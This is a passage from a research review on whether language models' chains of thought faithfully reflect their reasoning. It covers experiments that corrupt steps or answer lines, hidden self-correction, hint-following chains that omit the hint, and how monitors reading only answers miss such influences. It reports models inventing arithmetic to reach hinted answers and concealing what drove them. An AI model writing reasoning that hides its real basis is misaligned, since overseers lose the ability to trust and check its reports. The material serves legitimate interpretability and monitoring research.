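Some of the wrong answers did not follow the false step. In one problem, which starts with 30 squats and adds 5 each day, the correct answer is 45. When given the statement that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B treated the daily increase itself as growing and answered 60. The false statement influenced the model without becoming part of its calculation, so labeling every wrong answer as an error carried forward would misdescribe this case.

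von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the chains of nine reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The changes ranged from false facts to random characters and unrelated text from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered, with larger ones doing better, but the chains sometimes became more than three times as long. All nine had already solved every problem in the set, so the problems were well within their abilities.

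Paraphrasing lowered these models' accuracy, in contrast to the 2023 result. The paraphrases tended to remove expressions of doubt such as "wait", which the models seem to use as a cue to check their work. A drop in accuracy after rewording therefore doesn't necessarily mean the original words contained hidden information.

### The position of the altered step

Errors in early steps carry forward more often than errors in later ones. In Jia and Mu's experiment, errors carried forward 33.5% of the time when the change was made a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% at three quarters. von Recum and colleagues also found that early changes did more damage. An early change leaves the model less correct work to build on and more steps that the error can affect.

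The effect of position itself is uncertain. Among continuations from chains with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with no steady decline. Many of the late changes in this group came from BIG-Bench Hard, where errors carry forward more often anyway.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion about position in February 2026. They altered a step and cut the rest, but measured the model's confidence in the correct answer at once, without letting it continue. Let m be the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative, adjusted for the model's usual range of scores. The effect of the change is

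effect = 100 × (m_clean − m_altered) / |m_clean|

so an effect of 50 means that the gap has halved, and a negative effect means that it has grown.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. Depending on the model, the effect was largest at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, step 9 or 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task, and step 11 or 16 of 16 in a logic task. They place the peak at 70–85% of the chain and suggest that the steps after it contribute little, but the individual peaks range from 63% to 100%. For two of the three models, the effect in the logic task peaked at the last step, so the suggestion about later steps doesn't apply there.

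The two findings about position are compatible because the procedures differ. A model that continues freely can repair a late error using the correct steps before it. If the model has to answer immediately, a false statement near the end has its full effect. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could mean either that the model doesn't rely on the altered step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

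On the logic task, Gemma's average effect was −52.5, although it answered 99% of the problems correctly. Its confidence in the correct answer rose when a step was false and the rest of the chain was missing. Ye and colleagues interpret this to mean that Gemma had worked out the answer in advance and the chain was a distraction. The result shows that the intact chain wasn't supporting the answer in the expected way, but it doesn't show how Gemma got the answer.

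### Influence without faithfulness

If a model is given "12 × 8 = 86" and answers 66, the altered number influenced the answer, but the original chain was not necessarily faithful. The model may have computed 76 directly from the question, then written two steps that lead there. The alteration introduces a conflict between the text and that earlier result, and the model may follow the text. A model that obtained 76 by subtracting 20 from the written 96 would also answer 66 after the change, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two cases.

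A chain can also influence the answer but omit something else that influenced it. If the prompt contained a remark that the answer is 76, the model might have chosen steps that reach 76 because of that remark. Altering one of the steps could still change the answer, but the original chain would be unfaithful because it didn't mention the remark.

A model that ignores a change is not necessarily unfaithful in the plain sense either, since its chain can accurately describe a calculation it has already finished. Jia and Mu accept this and limit their claim to the chain's effect on the answer. Whether a model that openly corrects the change gives more evidence about the original chain is a separate question.

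They also looked for signs of the three outcomes in Gemma's internal activity. A classifier trained on that activity identified the judge's label 75% of the time, eight points better than always choosing the most common label. They then tried to change the outcome by shifting the activity in the directions the classifier had learned. The strongest shift changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where Gemma had carried an error forward, and had almost no effect where Gemma had ignored the altered step. The classifier predicts how the model will respond to a false step, but it does not identify the computation behind the original answer. Lanham and colleagues described the same gap in 2023, when they wrote that they could not know whether a chain was faithful to the model's internal reasoning without an independent view of that reasoning.

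## Altering a finished chain and asking for the answer

An experimenter can also alter one step and leave the later steps in place. The model then reads the question and the complete chain, including the error, and reports only an answer. In the pencil problem, the chain might read "12 × 8 = 86. 96 − 20 = 76. The answer is 76." If the model answers 76, the altered step may have had no influence on its answer, but the model may also have copied the last line or solved the question afresh. The continuation experiments prevent this copying by deleting the later steps.

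### The answer line

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how much copying affects experiments on finished chains. The chains are GSM8K solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 18." Garcia divided each chain into thirds and corrupted every step in one third by swapping operators, adding one to numbers and exchanging words like "plus" and "minus". Garcia then repeated the experiment without the answer line. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model.

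| Corrupted part | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

The model needs the chain, since it answers only 6% of the questions correctly without one. Each test corrupts a third of the chain by adding one to every number in it. When the chain includes the answer line, such as "The answer is 18", corrupting the last third lowers accuracy by 76 points, and corrupting either of the other thirds doesn't lower it. Without that line, corrupting the last third lowers accuracy by 4 points. The model is probably copying the corrupted line, "The answer is 19".

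The contrast between 76 and 4 points may be exaggerated. A four-step chain has only one or two steps in its last third, including the answer line, so removing that line may leave little there to corrupt. Garcia also reports the sample size for the 76-point drop as 100 problems in one place and 300 in another.

### Correct steps with a wrong answer line

A cleaner test keeps every step correct and changes only the last line. The model then receives this version of variant B: "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 20 = 76. The answer is 66." The table gives results for eight of Garcia's models.

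| Model | Accuracy with the correct line | Accuracy with a wrong line | Repeats the wrong answer | Accuracy from the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99% | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% | 8% |
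| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% | 30% |

Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters mostly repeat the wrong answer, but Qwen 2.5-32B almost never does. Its ability to solve the questions by itself doesn't explain this, because it repeated the wrong answer on only one of the 70 questions it could not answer without a chain.

The decline with size is less steep than the table suggests. Qwen 2.5-7B often wrote −260 for 260, and its 100% was calculated without regard to minus signs. Taking the signs into account lowers it to 30%, although none of the model's answers is correct on either count. The 100% also comes from a test set with a more forceful answer line. On the set that Garcia used for the 32B model, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time and Qwen 2.5-14B did so 6% of the time.

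Factors other than model size also matter. On the more forceful set, Qwen 2.5-14B repeated the wrong answer 18% of the time, compared with 48% for the newer Qwen3-14B.

The position of the wrong answer strongly affects how often a model repeats it. When Garcia moved it from the last step to a header above the question, the rate for Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 59% to 2%. The effect extends beyond arithmetic and chains from a dataset. Qwen 2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer on 76% of 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, and on 69% of the chains it had written itself.

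Reporting 66 is sensible if the model treats the task as finding the answer stated in the text. Garcia considered this possibility and tested whether instruction tuning causes the effect. It seems not to, because the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that tuning repeated the wrong answer even more often, 90% of the time. Garcia also limits the claim to chains that models read, and thinks they do work through the steps when they write a chain themselves.

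Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line independently. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B, with 300 problems in each cell:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The steps influence the answer, but a correct answer line hides most of that influence. Garcia concludes that the steps matter far less than the answer line, because corrupting them lowers accuracy by only 5 points when the line is correct. But when the line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points and reduce the share of answers that repeat the wrong line from 95% to 56%.

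### Three controls

Garcia proposes three controls for experiments that corrupt chains:

1. Question-only accuracy: give the model the question without a chain. If it does about as well as with the chain, its resistance to corrupted steps says nothing about whether it uses them.
2. Location of the answer text: record where each chain states its answer. If the answer always appears in the same place, repeat the experiment without it.
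3. Corruption at every position: corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

The pencil problem would fail the question-only control with most current models, because they would answer 76 without any chain.

The results weaken any claim that the last steps of a chain matter most if that claim is based on finished chains with an answer line. Garcia presents the experiment on Qwen 2.5-3B as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method and says it reverses such a conclusion. But Lanham and colleagues, like Jia and Mu, used the continuation procedure, so their models had no answer line to copy.

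Copying could still explain part of the late peak that Ye and colleagues found when they asked for an immediate answer, because a late step in an arithmetic chain often contains the final number, as in "96 − 20 = 76".

Garcia claims more generally that corruption does the most damage wherever the chain states the answer. One of the experiments suggests a different explanation. It used 60 synthetic problems with chains that never state the answer and begin by listing the quantities that later steps need. Corrupting the first third of the chain lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting either of the other thirds lowered it by 8 to 10 percentage points. The first third contained no answer to copy, so the model must have depended on the quantities there.

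These models all have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the main results apply only to chains with an explicit answer line. The problem had largely disappeared in Qwen 2.5-32B, which answered every question correctly without the answer line. Corrupting any third of the chain lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. Garcia did not test larger commercial models, so the results don't show how much the answer line would affect experiments on them.

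Removing the answer line can also lower accuracy on intact chains. When Garcia replaced it with "The calculation above gives the result", Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy on these chains fell from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore compared the two formats on the 76 of 300 problems that the model solved in both. On those problems, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 without it.

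### Correct answers after corrupted thinking

A model can more easily solve the question from scratch when it can show its work in the answer. Reasoning models usually do, writing a long stretch of "thinking" and then a separate answer section with a short solution. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens between the thinking and the answer section.

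GPT-5 wrote the beginning of a chain for each question, ending with a deliberate arithmetic error. The model under test continued the thinking from there and then wrote its answer. The experiment therefore begins like those in which a model continues from an altered step, but by the time the model writes its answer, the chain is complete and usually reaches a wrong conclusion.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The error 3 + 4 = 6 is inserted into the thinking of a 32-billion-parameter model, which continues from it to get 10 eggs left and $20. In its answer section, the model then calculates 3 + 4 = 7, finds 9 eggs left and gives the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the earlier result.

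Three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains, gave a correct answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of MATH500 cases. They corrected the error within the thinking in fewer than 6% of GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error in its thinking in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH500 cases, and gave a correct answer after wrong thinking in 20% and 11%, respectively.

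Phan and colleagues call this "hidden self-correction". The correction is hidden only from a reader who reads just the thinking, since the answer to the ducks problem includes the full calculation. If a grader removed the final "$18", a judge who saw only the thinking would pick $20, while one who also saw the rest of the answer section would probably pick $18.

They also tested other explanations for the correct answers, and the pattern persisted in every condition.

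| Condition | Explanation it tests | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| New problems that are not public | The model memorised the answer | The model solves the problem afresh |
| Question hidden | The model ignores the thinking and solves the question | The model solves the problem from facts in the thinking |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | The model ignores the thinking and solves the question | The model writes the phrase and solves the problem anyway |

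The new problems are good evidence against memorisation. The model can also recover when the question is hidden, so in that condition it must use something from the thinking. But these conditions do not rule out the model solving the problem afresh. In the ducks example, the thinking still mentions the 16 eggs, the 3, the 4 and the $2, and a model that redoes the sums from those numbers will reach $18 without detecting the error in 3 + 4 = 6.

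A useful control here would give the model only the question and let it skip the thinking and write its usual answer section. If the model solved about as many problems that way, we could explain the correct answers without assuming that it had detected the errors without saying so.

When no error is inserted, at most 1.9% of responses reach a correct answer after wrong thinking, and Phan and colleagues infer that the models seldom use this ability on their own chains. But wrong thinking is also rare in those tests. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model's thinking was wrong in 17.5% of cases, and it still answered correctly in about one in nine of those. That is far below its recovery rate after inserted errors, but its own errors are harder to overcome because they tend to occur in problems it finds difficult, while an inserted error usually falls in a problem it can solve.

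The evidence for an internal mechanism comes from changing the model's activity. Phan and colleagues averaged the activity during answers that recovered from wrong thinking, then subtracted the average activity during ordinary runs. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models about 5 points better at finding errors in other people's solutions. The difference therefore affects error correction. But it comes from activity during the answer, when the model may already be redoing the calculations, so it does not show that the model had detected the error before it began to answer.

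### Redundant steps

A useful step can appear to have no effect on the answer because another step carries the same information. Suppose the chain for the pencil problem reaches 76 and then checks the result another way: the 20 returned pencils fill 2.5 boxes, which leaves 9.5 boxes, and 9.5 × 8 = 76. If an experimenter alters only one of the two calculations, the model can still take 76 from the other. Neither calculation is necessary by itself, but the answer may change if both are wrong.

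Garcia's results contain the same kind of redundancy. The steps seemed to have almost no effect when a correct answer line repeated their result, and their effect became visible only when that line was wrong.

Testing every combination of steps would reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A chain with 100 steps already has 4,950 pairs. A method that needs fewer tests is to alter all the earlier steps together and see whether the step in question affects the answer when they are altered.

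### The True Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, released in October 2025, uses this method to score each step. The experiment cuts the chain after step s, adds the words "The final result is", and records the probability that the model gives the answer it gave after the full chain. It does this four times. Let C be the earlier steps, C′ the same steps with small changes to their numbers, and s′ the altered version of s. The True Thinking Score is

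TTS(s) = ½ × ( |P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)| )

where P is the probability of the original answer. The first difference shows whether the step matters when the earlier steps are intact, and the second shows whether it matters when they are wrong. Because the formula takes absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its answer scores as highly as one that supports it.

For the check in the pencil problem, the probabilities might be:

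| | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The differences are 0.03 and 0.70, so the score is about 0.37. An experiment that left the earlier steps intact would have measured only the 0.03 difference.

Most steps in real chains score very low. On AIME problems, the steps written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of them scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* concludes that the model uses only a few of the steps it writes.

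That conclusion is too strong, because the model has to answer immediately after each step in the experiment. Suppose step 10 of a 100-step chain calculates a quantity that all the later steps depend on. After step 10, the model is still far from the answer, so the probability of the original answer may be 1% whether the step is right or wrong. The step's score is then close to zero, even though an error in it could make every later step wrong.

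The example is realistic. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after the first step of its own GSM8K chains, the model answered only 2% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% after the whole chain. AIME solutions are usually much longer. The score is therefore probably too low for early steps, which fits the finding that later steps score higher on average.

A low score can also have other causes. The question stays in the prompt, so every step will appear unused if the model can answer without a chain. The model may also detect that a number is wrong and not use it. This is more likely with an error like "12 × 8 = 98" than with a number the model can't easily check.

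### Self-checking steps

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* reports that about 12% of the self-checking steps in the Qwen model's chains, and 21% of those in a smaller model, Nemotron, scored below 0.005. These steps appear in passages that begin with "Wait" and look like the model catching its own errors. In one chain, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes that it will compute the value more accurately, and gets 4.14 again. Each step of this check scored below 0.005.

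Most self-checking steps scored higher than that, and the two percentages do not show whether such steps are more likely than ordinary ones to have little effect on the answer. Redundancy with earlier steps also explains low scores less well here, because the score includes a comparison in which those earlier steps are wrong. For the checks with near-zero scores, altering the earlier steps made the model answer incorrectly even when the check still contained enough information to reach the correct answer.

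An experiment on the models' internal activity tested whether the score measures a real difference between steps. It subtracted the average activity for steps that scored zero from the average for steps that scored at least 0.9, then added the difference to altered steps that the model had been ignoring. On AMC problems, the Qwen model's correct answer became wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. For Nemotron, the figures were 36% and 5%. For a Llama model, the figure was 18%, less than the 25% from increasing the model's attention to the step. All figures are for the layer of the model where the change worked best.

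The comparison with altered earlier steps seems to add useful information. On MATH problems, selecting steps by the full score, rather than by only the comparison with intact earlier steps, raised this test's success rate from 10% to 38%.

The same change in activity also affected the idle self-checks. When the model had followed altered earlier steps to a wrong answer, adding the difference to the check restored the correct answer in up to 52% of cases. In those cases, the check contained usable information that the model had ignored. The situation is artificial because every earlier step containing a number is wrong, and a single correct check has to outweigh them all.

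## Telling unfaithful reasoning from harmless errors

In the experiments described in the last two sections, researchers changed a chain and checked whether the answer changed. In variant A of the pencil chain (12 × 8 = 86, then 86 − 20 = 76), the model made the errors itself and still reached the correct answer. Researchers interpret such chains as hiding the model's actual reasoning, as containing a slip, or as not recording the reasoning at all.

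### Three readings of an incoherent chain

The concealment reading is that the model got 76 in a way the chain does not show. Barez and colleagues take this view of silent error correction. A person who followed the written steps literally would not reach the answer, so something outside those steps must have produced it.

The case for unfaithfulness is most persuasive when the faulty step is too large to be a slip. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked at solutions to hard mathematics problems for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", in which the model uses clearly illogical reasoning to jump to a correct conclusion and doesn't admit it in the chain. When asked about the step in a separate conversation, the same model classifies it as illogical. Evidence that models can often answer miracle-step problems without reasoning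 also suggests unfaithfulness.

If the error is a slip, the model's computation was sound and only the text is wrong. A person can think 96, write 86, and still subtract from 96. If the model did the same, its use of the correct number would explain both of variant A's wrong equations. Omitted premises and unnecessary remarks can also be harmless. Most of the human-written derivations that failed a solver's check had incomplete citations, and one iGSM chain failed because of a capital letter.

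Language models may also reach one result by several routes at once. Barez and colleagues give the example of √144, where a model could recall the answer, calculate it and match the problem against similar ones. They report that a model still answered 12 after Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Barez and colleagues treat this redundancy as a cause of unfaithfulness, but it can also explain why an error in the written steps need not make the answer wrong.

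On the no-record reading, a chain can help a model without being a meaningful record of its reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the maze and iGSM experiments, and his colleagues argue for this view. Training that rewards correct answers favours any text that makes those answers more likely. If a scrambled chain can do that, "12 × 8 = 86" may help for reasons unrelated to multiplication. That line would then be neither a deception nor a slip, because both words assume that the text was supposed to report the model's reasoning.

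Puduppully and colleagues apply this caution to safety research. They cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which analysed the chains of a large group of interacting agents. METR reported that one agent's chain contained text about possibly sacrificing its own success for the group. If a chain isn't a record of the model's computation, that text alone doesn't establish what the agent was computing. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that useful reasoning may still have taken place when a chain is invalid, and that their experiments do not measure faithfulness.

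Under both the concealment and slip readings, a computation outside the text produced 76. A model that worked with 96 but wrote 86 has misreported its computation, so its chain is unfaithful in the plain sense even though the error is harmless. The source of the answer is what matters in practice, because a sound multiplication would also work on the next problem, while a memorised 76 would not.

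The best evidence for the no-record reading comes from small models trained on scrambled or borrowed chains. The reading fits less well when pretrained models calculate with an altered number and reach a wrong answer, as some did in the continuation experiments.

### Open and silent recovery from errors

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to separate these cases experimentally in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They applied the continuation procedure to valid chains for arithmetic word problems, changing a number in each. They checked by hand that the error would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it forward, so a correct answer meant that the model had recovered from the error.

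People then read each recovery and labelled it faithful if the model pointed out the error, or unfaithful if the model reached the correct answer without mentioning the error. "Open" and "silent" are more neutral names, because the labels depend only on the text.

Making the error larger and adding random typing errors earlier in the chain were the two changes that made all three models recover more often. The table shows how these changes affected open and silent recoveries.

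| Change | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 101 instead of 1 | More open, fewer silent | Slightly fewer open, many more silent | Slightly more open, many more silent |
| Ten wrong characters earlier in the chain | More open, fewer silent | Slightly fewer open, more silent | Slightly fewer open, more silent |

Prompting the models to notice and fix mistakes had a more uniform effect. All three recovered openly more often, and silent recoveries generally became less common.

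Yee and colleagues conclude that distinct mechanisms drive open and silent recovery. But a single mechanism could produce the same pattern if the model varies in how often it mentions a correction. Suppose a model recovers from 50% of small errors and mentions half of those recoveries, so that it recovers openly from 25% of the errors and silently from 25%. With large errors, it recovers 70% of the time. If it mentions 80% of these recoveries, the rates become 56% open and 14% silent, a shift like GPT-4's. If it mentions only 30%, they become 21% open and 49% silent, a shift like Claude's.

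The results show that a model's failure to mention an error is poor evidence that it missed the error. A number that is wrong by 101 is easier to notice than one that is wrong by 1, yet Claude did not mention the error in the additional cases where it recovered from a large one.

A third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied where the correct number was available. Open recovery was most common when the altered number had appeared correctly earlier, less common when it was the result of a new calculation, and least common when the same wrong result appeared twice. Silent recovery varied much less across these cases.

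Some silent recoveries look like ordinary slips. In one example, a 10-acre farm produces 5 tons of grapes per acre, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. The altered chain gives the yield as 7 tons per acre, but then calculates 10 × 5 = 50 and reaches the correct answer of 100 barrels. The 5 is in the question, so a reader can see where it came from and check the rest of the calculation. The annotation rule still puts this recovery in the same category as one where the corrected value has no visible source.

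### Steps written after the answer is settled

If a model settles on its answer before it finishes writing, an error in the remaining steps may not affect that answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for these later steps in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using seven sets of reasoning problems.

They used the logit lens, which treats a model's internal activity at an intermediate layer as if it came from the final layer. This gives a probability for every possible next token, including the correct answer. At the end of each step, they recorded whether the correct answer's probability was above 0.3 and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two results agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

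Five detectors then sorted the mismatches. Their categories overlap, and the last column gives each detector's share of 168,302 detections.

| Detector | What triggers it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | Probability and text disagree, and the probability has changed by less than 0.02 since the previous step | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps, but the text neither gains nor loses the answer | 19.9% |
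| Contradictory states | Probability and text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | Several steps of disagreement end in agreement, with no revision in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The model seems settled at least two steps before the text gives the answer | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues interpret the confabulated steps as text a model writes after settling on an answer. In one chain, the probability of the correct answer was above 0.8 from the first step, but the model wrote more than 30 further steps, including an announcement that it would verify the result.

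Another example fits the concealment interpretation well. The correct option for a physics question had a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps, but the written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58. The model also wrote that its result matched none of the options.

The 58% figure is weaker evidence than these examples because the detector can also fire when the model has not settled on an answer, if the answer is already in the text and the internal probability stays low. A check by Li and colleagues suggests that this could be common, since about 85% of the confabulated steps came from chains that did not trigger the premature convergence detector. A chain that continued for several steps between settling on the answer and stating it should trigger both detectors. Some of the 85% may come from chains that never state the correct answer, but the rest need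 a different explanation.

The measure can also miss an answer the model has already derived. In one chain, the model derived a minimum value of 16 and wrote it down, but the measured probability was 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

In 1,704 confabulated steps examined more closely, the probability of the correct answer averaged 0.85 and the preferred answer never changed. This supports Li and colleagues' interpretation for those steps, but they make up less than 2% of all the confabulated steps.

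They also tested whether the flagged steps affected the answer. In 1,733 chains where only the confabulated-step detector fired strongly, they replaced one flagged step with text of the same length from another chain, then had the model give a short answer.

| Text replaced | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Confabulated step | −0.2 |
| Nearby step | −2.0 |
| Randomly chosen other step | −2.1 |

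Replacing a confabulated step did almost no harm, but replacing any other step also did little, because most single steps in these chains weren't needed once the rest were in place. The test therefore separates the categories by only about two points. On PrOntoQA, however, a set of logic problems with invented words, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

In a second test, Li and colleagues cut the chain at a confabulated step and asked the model for its answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step. But they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer had its highest probability, so the model was likely to answer correctly. The advantage over a nearby step was 2.8 points, and it disappeared on the hardest mathematics and science questions.

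These results make it plausible that some incoherent steps do not affect the final answer. They do not show whether such a step is unfaithful reasoning or a harmless error, since it could disguise an answer recalled from memory or incorrectly repeat a calculation that the model has already done correctly.

### Human labels for individual chains

A benchmark with reliable labels would let researchers test their methods on individual chains. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,183 chains from four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts on language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps responsible.

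| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the chains with correct answers are unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers.

Chance-corrected agreement between the two annotators ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects. It was calculated on the final labels, after the annotators had worked separately, discussed their disagreements, cross-checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they could not resolve. The figures are therefore better evidence that two people can reach a consensus than that a third person would give the same labels.

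The larger problem is that the labels may not measure faithfulness. Shen and colleagues use "faithful" in the plain sense, but they acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly. Their annotators looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, and the most common, at 24%, was a skipped step. Variant C, "96, so 76", skips a step, but a model could have written it after subtracting the 20 pencils correctly. The annotators could not tell from the text whether the model had done that or guessed.

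Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detection methods. The table averages their F1 scores over the four subjects.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Add a mistake and see whether the answer changes | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Language model judges each step | 67 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
| Language model judges the whole chain for faithfulness | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

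The language-model judges do best overall, but they have an advantage because they read the same text as the annotators. Adding a mistake to the reasoning measures its influence on the answer, which the annotators did not observe. This method's low scores show that influence and the textual signs differ, but not which is the better guide to the model's computation.

Shen and colleagues also conclude from the lower F1 scores on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini that stronger models write more deceptively plausible chains. Part of that drop comes from the metric itself, because F1 tends to fall when the category to detect is rarer. Even random guessing scores about 15 points lower on these two models than on the others.

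### Coherent chains that omit what drove the answer

A chain can also be free of errors and still leave out the main reason for its answer. To show this, researchers put a known influence in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for the new question and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 36%, although elsewhere they give 36% as the share of answers that changed.

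In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models trained to reason at length a prompt with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the model used the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a trigonometry example from Barez and colleagues, the hint gave the answer as 4, and the model invented arithmetic to reach it.

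*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the chain of thought with the text of the answer. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Young kept the 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, then searched both texts for words like "professor" or "leaked".

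| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The chains mention these hints in almost 88% of cases, but a monitor that reads only the answers would miss most of them. The rates differ widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its chain in 93% of cases and never in its answers, whereas Qwen3.5-27B left it out of the answer in only 20%. The rates also varied with the kind of hint, and when models followed a professor's opinion, 59% of the responses mentioned it in both the chain and the answer.

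The 88% doesn't contradict the much lower rates for Claude and DeepSeek-R1, because a chain can include a keyword without stating that the hint decided the answer. For example, a chain that contains "the professor may be wrong" counts as mentioning the hint even if it never attributes the answer to the professor's opinion. Young also distinguishes mentioning a hint from acknowledging its influence, and does not claim to measure faithfulness. A companion study by Young found that changing only the classifier could shift measured rates by up to 30 percentage points.

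Some of the 11.8% may not involve a hidden influence. Young counted any response that matched the suggested wrong answer, even if the model would have chosen that answer anyway. Visual-pattern hints produced only 186 matches in about 6,000 responses. If coincidences occur at that rate for every kind of hint, they account for about 1,100 of the 10,506 cases, close to the 1,236 in which neither text mentions the hint. The true number of coincidences is probably lower, since some of the 186 responses must have followed the pattern.

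A coherent chain of thought can also leave out an influence on the answer that researchers didn't plant. Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered each question ten times.

A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 points and the difference matched a general bias towards yes or no on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of 4,834 pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

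One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reasoned about hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When the places were swapped, the same reasoning should have led to yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. The published chain for the swapped question includes the claim that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents.

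Neither chain mentions the order of the places, which is the only difference between the questions. But the experiment doesn't prove that the model chose its answer before its argument. The wording might have changed which facts or standards the model recalled, and those could then have led to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues argue against this explanation, partly because the model's internal activity before it began to reason already carried some information about the bias. They describe their measure as behavioural and say that a chain can pass it without reflecting the model's internal computation.

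Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a valid method but a poor description of its computation. Because the model gave this explanation after answering, the experiment is better evidence about after-the-fact explanations than about chains of thought.

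### When the model needs the chain

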